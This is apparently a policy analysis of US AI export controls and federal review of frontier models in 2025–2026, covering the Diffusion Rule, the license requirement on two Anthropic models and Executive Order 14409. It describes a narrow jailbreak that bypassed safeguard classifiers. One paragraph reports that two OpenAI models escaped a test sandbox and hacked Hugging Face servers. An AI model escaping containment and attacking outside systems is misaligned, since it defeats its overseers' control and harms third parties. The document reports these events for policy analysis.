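The Trump administration objected mainly to the rule's burden. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes BIS, under its new leadership, calling it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and likely to "stymie American innovation". The chipmaker Nvidia had opposed the rule from the start, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

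These complaints apply more to the chip quotas than to 4E091. Few companies were training models with 10^26 operations, and a company that kept its weights in the United States did not need a license. The control on weights would still have inconvenienced the companies it covered, because they would have had to trace the origin of their training data and estimate a value of T that BIS had not published.

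The treatment of allies is harder to defend. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the list. A company in Berlin could receive covered weights under the exception, while one in Warsaw faced a presumption of denial, although Poland belongs to the EU and NATO. The claim over foreign-made models would have made this worse, because French and German developers would have needed American permission to sell their own weights to much of Europe. BIS let other countries negotiate larger chip quotas by giving security assurances, but those agreements did not add them to the list for weights.

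Enforcement would also have been difficult. Chips pass through customs, but the weights of a large model fit on a portable drive. BIS would have depended on developers to count their own training operations honestly. The license requirement would not have stopped thieves, so protection against theft came mostly from the security conditions. But 4E091 attached those conditions only to copies sent abroad and did not require American developers to protect the originals kept in the United States.

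The rule left an even larger gap by allowing developers to publish their weights. A developer that could not get a license to send its weights to one customer in Brazil could legally publish them for everyone, including that customer and the Chinese military. BIS accepted this "for now" because it thought the benefits of open models outweighed their risks. It could also assume that companies which had spent heavily on a closed model would rarely want to give it away. But the control would have worked only as long as companies kept the best models closed for commercial reasons.

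### The decision not to enforce it

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it had told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. It called Biden's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised to formally rescind the rule and replace it. As a result, no company had to obtain a license under 4E091 in practice.

Neither document had appeared by June 2026. In its spring 2025 regulatory agenda, BIS had announced a plan to rescind only "portions" of the rule and issue a more streamlined framework. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) links that plan to a final rule that BIS sent to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and had withdrawn by March 13.

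Senator Elizabeth Warren then asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to consider the rule's legal status. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), decided May 12, GAO found that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, because an agency must go through rulemaking to repeal a regulation. Commerce accepted that the text remained in the Code of Federal Regulations but argued that its announcement was only a first step toward repeal.

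GAO agreed about the planned repeal but not about the order to stop enforcement, which was already final and applied to every exporter. It concluded that the order was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect. Congress can then vote to disapprove them.

The decision did not restart enforcement. On June 30, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) still described the rule as subject to a non-enforcement policy.

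Exporters nevertheless face some legal risk while the text remains in force. The law firm Pillsbury points out that the government has five years to bring a case under the Export Control Reform Act. If a developer sent covered weights to a Brazilian company in June 2026 without a license, a later administration could in principle bring a case until June 2031. Having relied on BIS's announcement would probably be a good defense.

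## The June 2026 export license requirement on two Anthropic models

The Commerce Department used export law to restrict two AI models by name thirteen months after it stopped enforcing the weights rule. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it needed a license before giving any foreign person access to either model, and Anthropic shut both down for everyone. Lutnick let approved partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26, and he withdrew the whole requirement on June 30.

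Lutnick did this with an is-informed letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment to control sales to particular customers that might be involved with weapons of mass destruction. The letter to Anthropic was far broader, covering every foreign customer in every country.

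### From release to withdrawal

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The company gave Mythos 5 only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program, and offered Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company says the government helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

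The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and took effect immediately. It required an individual license to export the models "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

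Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so Americans lost access too. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was still evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to trace every internal tool that might be sending requests to either model, since an automated request on behalf of a foreign employee could also count as an export.

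On June 26, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that their talks had produced "significant progress". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Anthropic could now share Mythos 5 without a license with its foreign employees and with organizations named in an annex, including their foreign employees. Fortune (2026) reports more than 100 approved American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

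Fable 5 remained restricted, although it was the version with more safeguards. This makes some sense if the government was mainly worried about who used the model, because it could vet a hundred organizations but not the general public. The same day, OpenAI released its next model only to approved partners, at the government's request.

Lutnick's June 30 letter ended the license requirement for both models. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had committed to detecting and addressing security risks, working with the government on standards for current and future releases, and reporting malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

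Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide on July 1. It was still coordinating with the government on Mythos 5 access for more U.S. and foreign partners, so some limits on Mythos 5 remained after the license requirement ended.

### How serious was the bypass?

In his first letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, but did not describe the evidence. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes a fuller account from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass, and that Anthropic refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He compared the result to a working "cyber weapon" and described the export order as a last resort.

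Anthropic disputed how much the bypass had revealed. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which gets a model to do one specific thing it should refuse. A universal jailbreak would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, and testers had not found one for Fable 5. Anthropic argued that no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so recalling any model that has one would halt nearly all new releases.

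Anthropic later reported that several models less capable than Fable 5, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate an attack, and Anthropic said every model it tested could do the same, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, shutting down Fable 5 did little to keep a foreign intelligence service from getting what the Amazon researchers had found.

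But the comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. The government may have feared that the same bypass would produce more dangerous results on harder targets, since Fable 5 has the abilities of Mythos 5 underneath its safeguards. Anthropic said the technique exposed no such abilities. The government is not known to have published evidence that would settle the question.

On June 14, a group of security experts asked Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the restrictions. Reuters counted more than 80 signatories, and SecurityWeek more than 100, including people from Adobe and Nvidia. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They also complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber,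 Tech Customers*. These points are somewhat at odds, because the less the models stood out, the less defenders lost by switching to others. The experts' request for an open, scientific way to assess such risks was more convincing.

Some observers suspected that the export order was politically motivated. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the order. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. None of this proves retaliation, but Lutnick never published a technical reason for treating Fable 5 differently from its rivals.

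Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that reviewers at the National Security Agency had also raised concerns. When members asked who had done the analysis, Kessler named CAISI.

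### CAISI and the repaired safeguards

Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. The company argued that the Amazon bypass had unblocked only requests within this margin and had produced routine defensive work.

During the talks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

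CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic is the only source for this, because officials had told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its assessments. If the report is accurate and covers the old safeguards too, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of protections that Lutnick had found inadequate. He may have judged that even one gap was unacceptable in a model this capable, but he did not say how strong the safeguards had to be.

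Anthropic proposed a way to judge future cases, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They would score each jailbreak on four questions:

- Capability gain. How much further does it take an attacker than existing tools, including weaker models?
- Breadth. For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
- Ease of use. Does it work on the first try, or does it need skilled prompting and many attempts?
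- Discoverability. Is the technique already online, or does finding it take specialist knowledge?

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low on at least the first two. The government could score it differently based on the same report, particularly on capability gain. The June proposal was also about how developers should respond, and it set no score at which the government should step in.

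### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied first on section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members from both parties asked whether Lutnick had followed the interagency and public notice process that, on their reading, section 4817(b)(2) requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. Kessler later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that an is-informed letter did not need one. His answer describes how BIS normally handles such letters, but it doesn't settle whether section 4817 has stricter requirements.

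The second ground was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations. According to Cyber Security News, this provision lets BIS require a license for exports that are too likely to serve a foreign military intelligence service. The provision covers a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

Mayer Brown sees some factual basis for the finding of risk in the models' reported capabilities, but no precedent for a worldwide license requirement on this ground. To apply section 744.22(b) to a Danish bank that uses Fable 5 to check its own software, for example, Commerce would have to explain how the bank's access might help Chinese or Russian military intelligence. Someone at the bank could pass on a login, but so could someone at an American bank, and Lutnick did not restrict domestic customers.

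### When is using a model an export?

The order also depended on a new reading of export law, in three respects:

- The model was the controlled item. The weights rule had covered only the weights. Export law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not name that item. The regulations do list "models" among the forms technology can take, but Mayer Brown traces the word to 1996 or earlier, well before anyone had today's AI models in mind.
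- Remote access was an export. BIS had taken the opposite view in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. Under those opinions, a company that lets foreigners use its software over the internet does not export anything, so long as it does not hand over the technology or source code. All three were still on the agency's website in June.
- The requirement covered every foreign person. It applied in allied countries and inside the United States.

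Inside the United States, Commerce relied on the deemed export rule. Suppose a Canadian researcher works for Anthropic in San Francisco on a temporary visa. If a colleague gives her controlled technology or source code, the law treats this as an export to Canada, even though nothing has left the country. If exporting that technology to Canada requires a license, Anthropic must get one before she sees it. The rule stops applying to her once she becomes a U.S. permanent resident or citizen.

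The rule is fairly easy to apply to someone who works with the model weights, but much harder to apply to someone who only asks the model questions.

| Who has access, and how | Commerce's theory | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canadian researcher in San Francisco, working with the weights | Deemed export to Canada | Saying which controlled item the weights are needed for |
| The same researcher, typing questions into Fable 5 | Deemed export to Canada | She sees answers, but no weights or source code |
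| Customer in Toronto, using Fable 5 over the internet | Export to Canada | The three BIS opinions on remote access |
| American citizen in Ohio | None | Lost access only because Anthropic could not check nationality |

A deemed export requires a "release" of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt is not a release. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. Someone who uses Fable 5 never sees its weights, architecture or source code.

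The government's best answer is probably distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers such as DeepSeek of copying its models' abilities this way. If enough replies can reproduce much of a model, access resembles a slow transfer of the technology.

Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programs run as object code, from which a skilled engineer can, with effort, recover something like the source code. The regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports, so the possibility of extraction alone does not seem enough to create one. The comparison is good, though a court might be more sympathetic if the government could show that these particular models had been distilled on a large scale.

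Rozenshtein considers a different theory, in which the model's answers are the technology. An answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool could count as information necessary to develop that tool, and it plainly reaches the user. But this theory supports controls only on dangerous answers, and Lutnick restricted the whole model, including its help with contracts and spreadsheets. To defend a blanket ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, which was in dispute.

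Commerce's case for requiring a license was therefore strongest for foreign employees who handled the weights and much weaker for ordinary users, who were most of the people affected. The department's more conventional control, the unenforced entry for model weights, did not cover people who use a model over the internet.

### A list of two products

Lutnick identified the restricted models by product name. He set no compute threshold and published no test score. Naming the models was practical for an emergency order because Anthropic knew at once which ones it had to withdraw.

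Other developers learned very little about how the requirement might apply to them. The House members asked Lutnick whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and what criteria he would use to lift the requirement. In his later letters, he credited Anthropic's progress and commitments but did not publish a standard. Spencer Fane points out that the June 30 letter also gave no criteria for reimposing the requirement and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

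Product names are also a poor way to define the danger. A threshold based on compute or underlying ability would treat Fable 5 and Mythos 5 alike, because they are the same model. Because the requirement named specific products, it didn't cover rivals with similar abilities or any successors.

Lutnick instead dealt with future models through commitments from Anthropic. Their exact terms are not public, but Anthropic promised in its announcement to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for its research. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reports that in September, after months of conflict with Anthropic, Lutnick said he trusted the company because "They've done what we asked".

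The letter may also influence companies it did not name. Kessler told the House that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary testing process in the executive order President Trump signed ten days before the letter.

### The lawsuit and later export rules

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23 (*Legion LegalTech v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225). Its platform depended on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. Legion claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm and asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside.

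Legion argued that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The second act bars controls on "informational materials", which Legion said included Fable 5. This argument was probably weaker than the first, because Lutnick had not relied on the second act.

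Legion dropped its claims after the government withdrew the requirement, as Sawicki (2026) reports in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. No court ruled on whether access to a model is an export.

Congress could settle part of the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It then went to the Senate Banking Committee. On July 30, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) still described it as moving through Congress. No Senate vote on it is known.

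Critics of the June letter cite the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power now. Its Senate sponsors give that reading some support, since they introduced the bill on the ground that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address" remote access (Office of Sen. McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). BIS had also been telling companies since 2009 that it did not regulate this kind of access, so it is not very convincing to read the bill as confirming a power the agency already had, though legislators sometimes write bills for that purpose.

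Even if the bill passes, it might not cover models. Its sponsors were mainly concerned with Chinese companies that rent American chips through the cloud. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* criticizes the Senate text for defining cloud infrastructure services too narrowly, and a service that answers questions with a finished model may well fall outside that definition. The House text refers to remote access to items in general, which would give BIS a better argument that the bill covers models, provided that a model is an "item".

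No similar letter to another AI developer had become public by December 2026. This is only weak evidence that BIS has sent none, because is-informed letters are normally confidential, and the public learned of this one when Anthropic announced it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a general rule on remote access, which took effect on November 19. The rule covers advanced chips and servers, according to the agency's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Exporters now need a license to send these chips to data centers that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and other embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This part of the rule controls hardware shipments, so BIS did not need to treat remote access itself as an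 export.

The November rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and removed the weights of advanced models from the export regulations' list of controlled items, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS has published no rule on access to the models themselves.

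## The June 2026 executive order on covered frontier models

On June 2, 2026, ten days before Lutnick restricted the two Anthropic models, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which was meant to deal with such models by agreement. The order created the category of "covered frontier model". Whether a model falls into it depends on a classified test of the model's ability to carry out cyber operations. Much of the three-page official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the defense of government computers and critical infrastructure. Section 3 sets out how the government may review models.

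### From Mythos Preview to the signed order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model than Mythos 5. The model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic limited access to about 50 organizations. OpenAI announced its own model for cyber work, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* credits these two models with reshaping the administration's approach to AI. By early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described the White House as about to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models.

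Officials disagreed for months about how far the order should go. Tom's Hardware cites reports of an early draft that would have made government review mandatory. A later version, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described on May 20, was voluntary. Under that version, developers would have shared their models with the government at least 90 days before public release and given certain critical infrastructure providers access. Trump abandoned that draft, and the order he signed in June allows up to 30 days. Mondaq calls this a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation.

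David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could complete the review alongside their other preparations without delaying a launch. In the same post, quoted in Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), he said lawyers had told him the 30 days were calendar days.

The two periods also end at different points. The May draft set a minimum of 90 days before public release, while the signed order sets a maximum of 30 days before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", meaning organizations that get a model early. Many reports miss this difference, including CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), which both describe a review before public release.

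If a developer planned to give a model to partners on September 1 and to the public on October 15, the government would have received it by July 17 under the May draft. Under the signed order, the government would receive it on August 2 at the earliest, which is 16 days later and 74 days before the public release. If the developer instead released the model to everyone at once, the difference would be the full 60 days, assuming that the period then runs up to the public release. The order does not address that case, and it sets no waiting period between the partners' access and the public's.

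### Who designates a model, and what follows

Section 3(a) gave the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. NIST, which houses the government's existing testing center, had only a consulting role.

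The NSA's director makes the final determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defense officials. The phrase "such a determination" could mean setting the threshold or deciding that a particular model has crossed it. Tom's Hardware uses the first reading, while *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) uses the second. The director probably does both, since few others could apply a secret threshold.

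The NSA, an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, breaks into foreign computer systems and helps protect American ones, so it is well qualified to judge a model's hacking ability. Hickok objects that the order also involves an intelligence agency in deciding which outside organizations get the best models first.

Designation puts no duty on the developer. Under section 3(b), developers can take three voluntary steps:

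1. Ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The framework must include conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property.
3. Work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will get early access.

In a separate part of the order, Trump told CISA to help government agencies and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The reasoning is that a model that can find flaws for an attacker can also find them for the people who have to fix them.

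Choosing partners jointly is reasonable because the government may know of a weakness in the power grid that a developer does not, and can point the developer to the operators who most need a head start. But the order contains no criteria for the choice, as Mondaq notes. Early access is valuable to a company that gets it before its rivals, so officials could use it to reward friends. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the provision could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The Pentagon was already in conflict with Anthropic, which it had labeled a supply chain risk.

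The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that reviewing the models would gather sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems, which would attract attackers. It also questions whether 30 days is long enough to find the models' risks.

### What a cyber test leaves out

President Trump's order tests only for cyber capability. President Biden's 2023 definition of a dual-use foundation model also covered models that help with biological or chemical weapons or escape human control.

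Biology is the clearest example of a risk the definition can miss. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, but was mediocre at exploiting software, would not be a covered frontier model. This may be rare among the leading general-purpose models, because they tend to improve in many subjects at once. The order also does not limit reviewers of covered models to cyber tests, so they could test biological capabilities too. Specialized models trained on DNA or protein sequences would almost certainly not be covered.

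A cyber test covers part of the risk of losing control of a model, since an AI agent usually needs some hacking skill to break out of a secure environment. But, like CAISI's cyber tests, it gives little evidence of what a model will do unprompted. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the two was still unreleased, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. A review shortly before release comes too late to prevent this kind of accident.

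The timing of the review is also the main difficulty with automated AI research. A model that can do much of the work of building its successor could greatly speed up AI development while its developer uses it privately. The government's 30-day review depends on a planned release, so it never begins if the developer keeps the model for its own use. The developer could still ask whether the model is covered, but it has little reason to.

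The narrow test has practical advantages. Officials already had concrete evidence of a cyber problem from Mythos Preview, and a hacking test often has a clear result, because the model either breaks into the target or fails. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a broader shift from AI safety, such as making models act on human values, to AI security.

### How a developer learns whether its model is covered

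Because the test is classified, developers cannot apply it themselves, as they could a compute threshold, and have to ask the government. The order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which does not guarantee that a company will learn the threshold or even its own model's score. Hickok warns that developers without a security clearance may not find out.

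A small company whose new coding model turns out to be very good at finding bugs may not know whether the order covers the model. It could compare the model with others on public cybersecurity tests and guess, or it could approach the government, hand over the model and perhaps delay the launch. If the NSA's director designates the model as covered, the company can still decline the review without breaking any law. It cannot appeal the designation under the order, which creates no rights enforceable against the government.

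Some secrecy makes sense. Hickok accepts that publishing the benchmark could show adversaries which attacks the government can and cannot detect. Developers could also train a model to score just below a published threshold. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but adding a public screen, based on compute or capability, that officials would update as models improve. A company whose model met the screen's criteria would know to expect a review. This would solve much of the problem with little loss of secrecy, because a compute figure reveals nothing about the NSA's tests.

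Without a public test for which models are covered, the system relies on developers to judge whether theirs qualify. One source told Axios in September that the government was in effect telling the industry "you know what I mean". That may be enough for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which talk to officials regularly, but it gives very little guidance to a company about to reach the frontier for the first time.

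### The unpublished framework

On August 3, a White House official announced that the voluntary framework had been finished by its August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official said the administration was also talking to "many more" companies but would not describe the framework's contents. Many observers had expected to read the framework because the order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework itself. The official said the White House would not "broadcast" a document to everyone merely because it was unclassified.

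White House staff went through the document with selected companies the next day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among them, and *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) adds Nvidia. Nobody was allowed to scan or photograph the final version, so the companies that saw it have had to rely largely on memory (Axios, *Scoop*, September 9, 2026).

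What the public knows therefore comes from anonymous accounts of these meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4 has the most detail:

- Coverage. A covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either of those terms.
- Security. During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with limits on employees' access, and logs would record everyone who used it.
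- Reviewers. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, and no single office would be in charge.
- Version. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were as close as possible to the ones they planned to release. This would avoid the trouble that government testers had with an unfinished version of OpenAI's o1 in 2024.

The accounts differ on how much the framework covers. The Wall Street Journal report *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) describes state-of-the-art capabilities "in cybersecurity and hacking", as measured by benchmarks, while Axios' wording could include biological risks. The Journal's version fits the order better, since the order provides only for a cyber test.

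Either version is hard to reconcile with a cyber threshold, because the standard for "state of the art" rises whenever a better model comes out, while the threshold changes only when officials change it. Suppose the threshold on the NSA's test is 60 and the best model in August scores 70. By December the best model scores 90, and a smaller developer finishes one that scores 70. The new model is as dangerous as August's leader and well above the threshold, but it is not state of the art. The leaked accounts do not explain which criterion would decide whether it is covered. Ramkumar's sources expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to be covered and thought that Meta and SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI, might not be.

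Some parts of the process appear to be missing. Axios reported in September that companies still had questions about how to approach the government and who would review their models. The final version also had no procedure for publicly reporting accidents before a model's release, although the Hugging Face attack had shown why one might be useful. It was also unclear whether foreign governments could be trusted partners, which matters to allies such as Britain that test models themselves.

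*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right called in September for the framework to be published. Several senators also wrote to the administration for information. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and who has access to it. On December 3, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported the newest official statement on frontier models, which sets dates for the separate September accord. CNA's account does not mention the June framework. No official text of the framework is known to have appeared by early December.

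### The exemption for open-weight models

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three other anonymous sources who confirm the exemption for open models. Axios reports that the framework also says nothing in it restricts open models after their release. The framework is narrower than the executive order, which allows the NSA's director to designate any AI model that passes the threshold.

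At the time, the exemption probably had little practical effect, because open models were still behind the best closed ones. It will matter more if they catch up. A developer cannot recall published weights, so a review before release is most useful for open models, which the framework exempts.

Many of the best open models are Chinese, but including open models would not have brought Chinese developers into a voluntary American process. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser in the Biden White House, worries that exempting open models could help Chinese companies that make them.

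Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports a different worry among smaller American and open-source developers, who fear customers will come to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Both effects are possible, since a developer outside the review avoids its burdens but cannot tell a cautious bank that the government has examined its model.

### GPT-5.6, Astra and Argon

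OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the first important test of the new approach, before the framework existed. On June 24, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company would begin with a limited preview at the government's request, according to The Information. The preview started on June 26 with access for about 20 companies (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). The administration reportedly approved a broad launch on July 8.

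OpenAI confirmed in its announcement that it was limiting the preview at the government's request. It said it had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities, and had told them about its partners' participation. Altman wrote publicly that the company had been planning an open launch. OpenAI also objected that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*.

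Other details come from anonymous or secondhand accounts. A single source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) says that two White House offices, responsible for cyber and science policy, made the request and wanted only government-approved partners. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) repeats The Information's report that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". This goes well beyond OpenAI's public statement. If officials approved each customer, they could have refused any of them, whereas OpenAI kept control of the list if it only told officials who its partners were.

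The request also covered more models than a capability threshold would have. GPT-5.6 came in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, and OpenAI held back all of them. Sol was the most powerful, while OpenAI described Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, and Luna as its cheapest model. Sacks had written that the framework was meant to apply "only to models that represent a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", and by OpenAI's description Terra and Luna were not such models. Officials may have wanted to check that description first, but no published explanation gives their reasons.

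Less is known about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated as having a "critical" level of cyber capability. Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed it, and he called the process productive. He told Axios that the review was not mandatory but that "we of course did it", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. Neither OpenAI nor the government is known to have said how long the review took, what it found, or whether the NSA's director formally designated Astra as a covered frontier model.

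Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 and gave it first to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts. The company said it was voluntarily giving the government early access and presented the gradual release as its own safety measure, but did not say that officials had asked for the delay. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* reports that the wide release will happen only after government testing ends, but Google's quoted statements refer more generally to gathering feedback from testers. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that Google had not announced a public release date.

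Argon's schedule also does not clearly match the order, under which the government sees a model before other trusted partners do. Google announced access for both at the same time, so the government may or may not have received it first.

### Is the review a license in practice?

Trump's order does not create a licensing scheme, which would forbid an activity unless the government permits it. Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Just Security adds that the administration could not lawfully have created one without a supporting statute, and the order names none.

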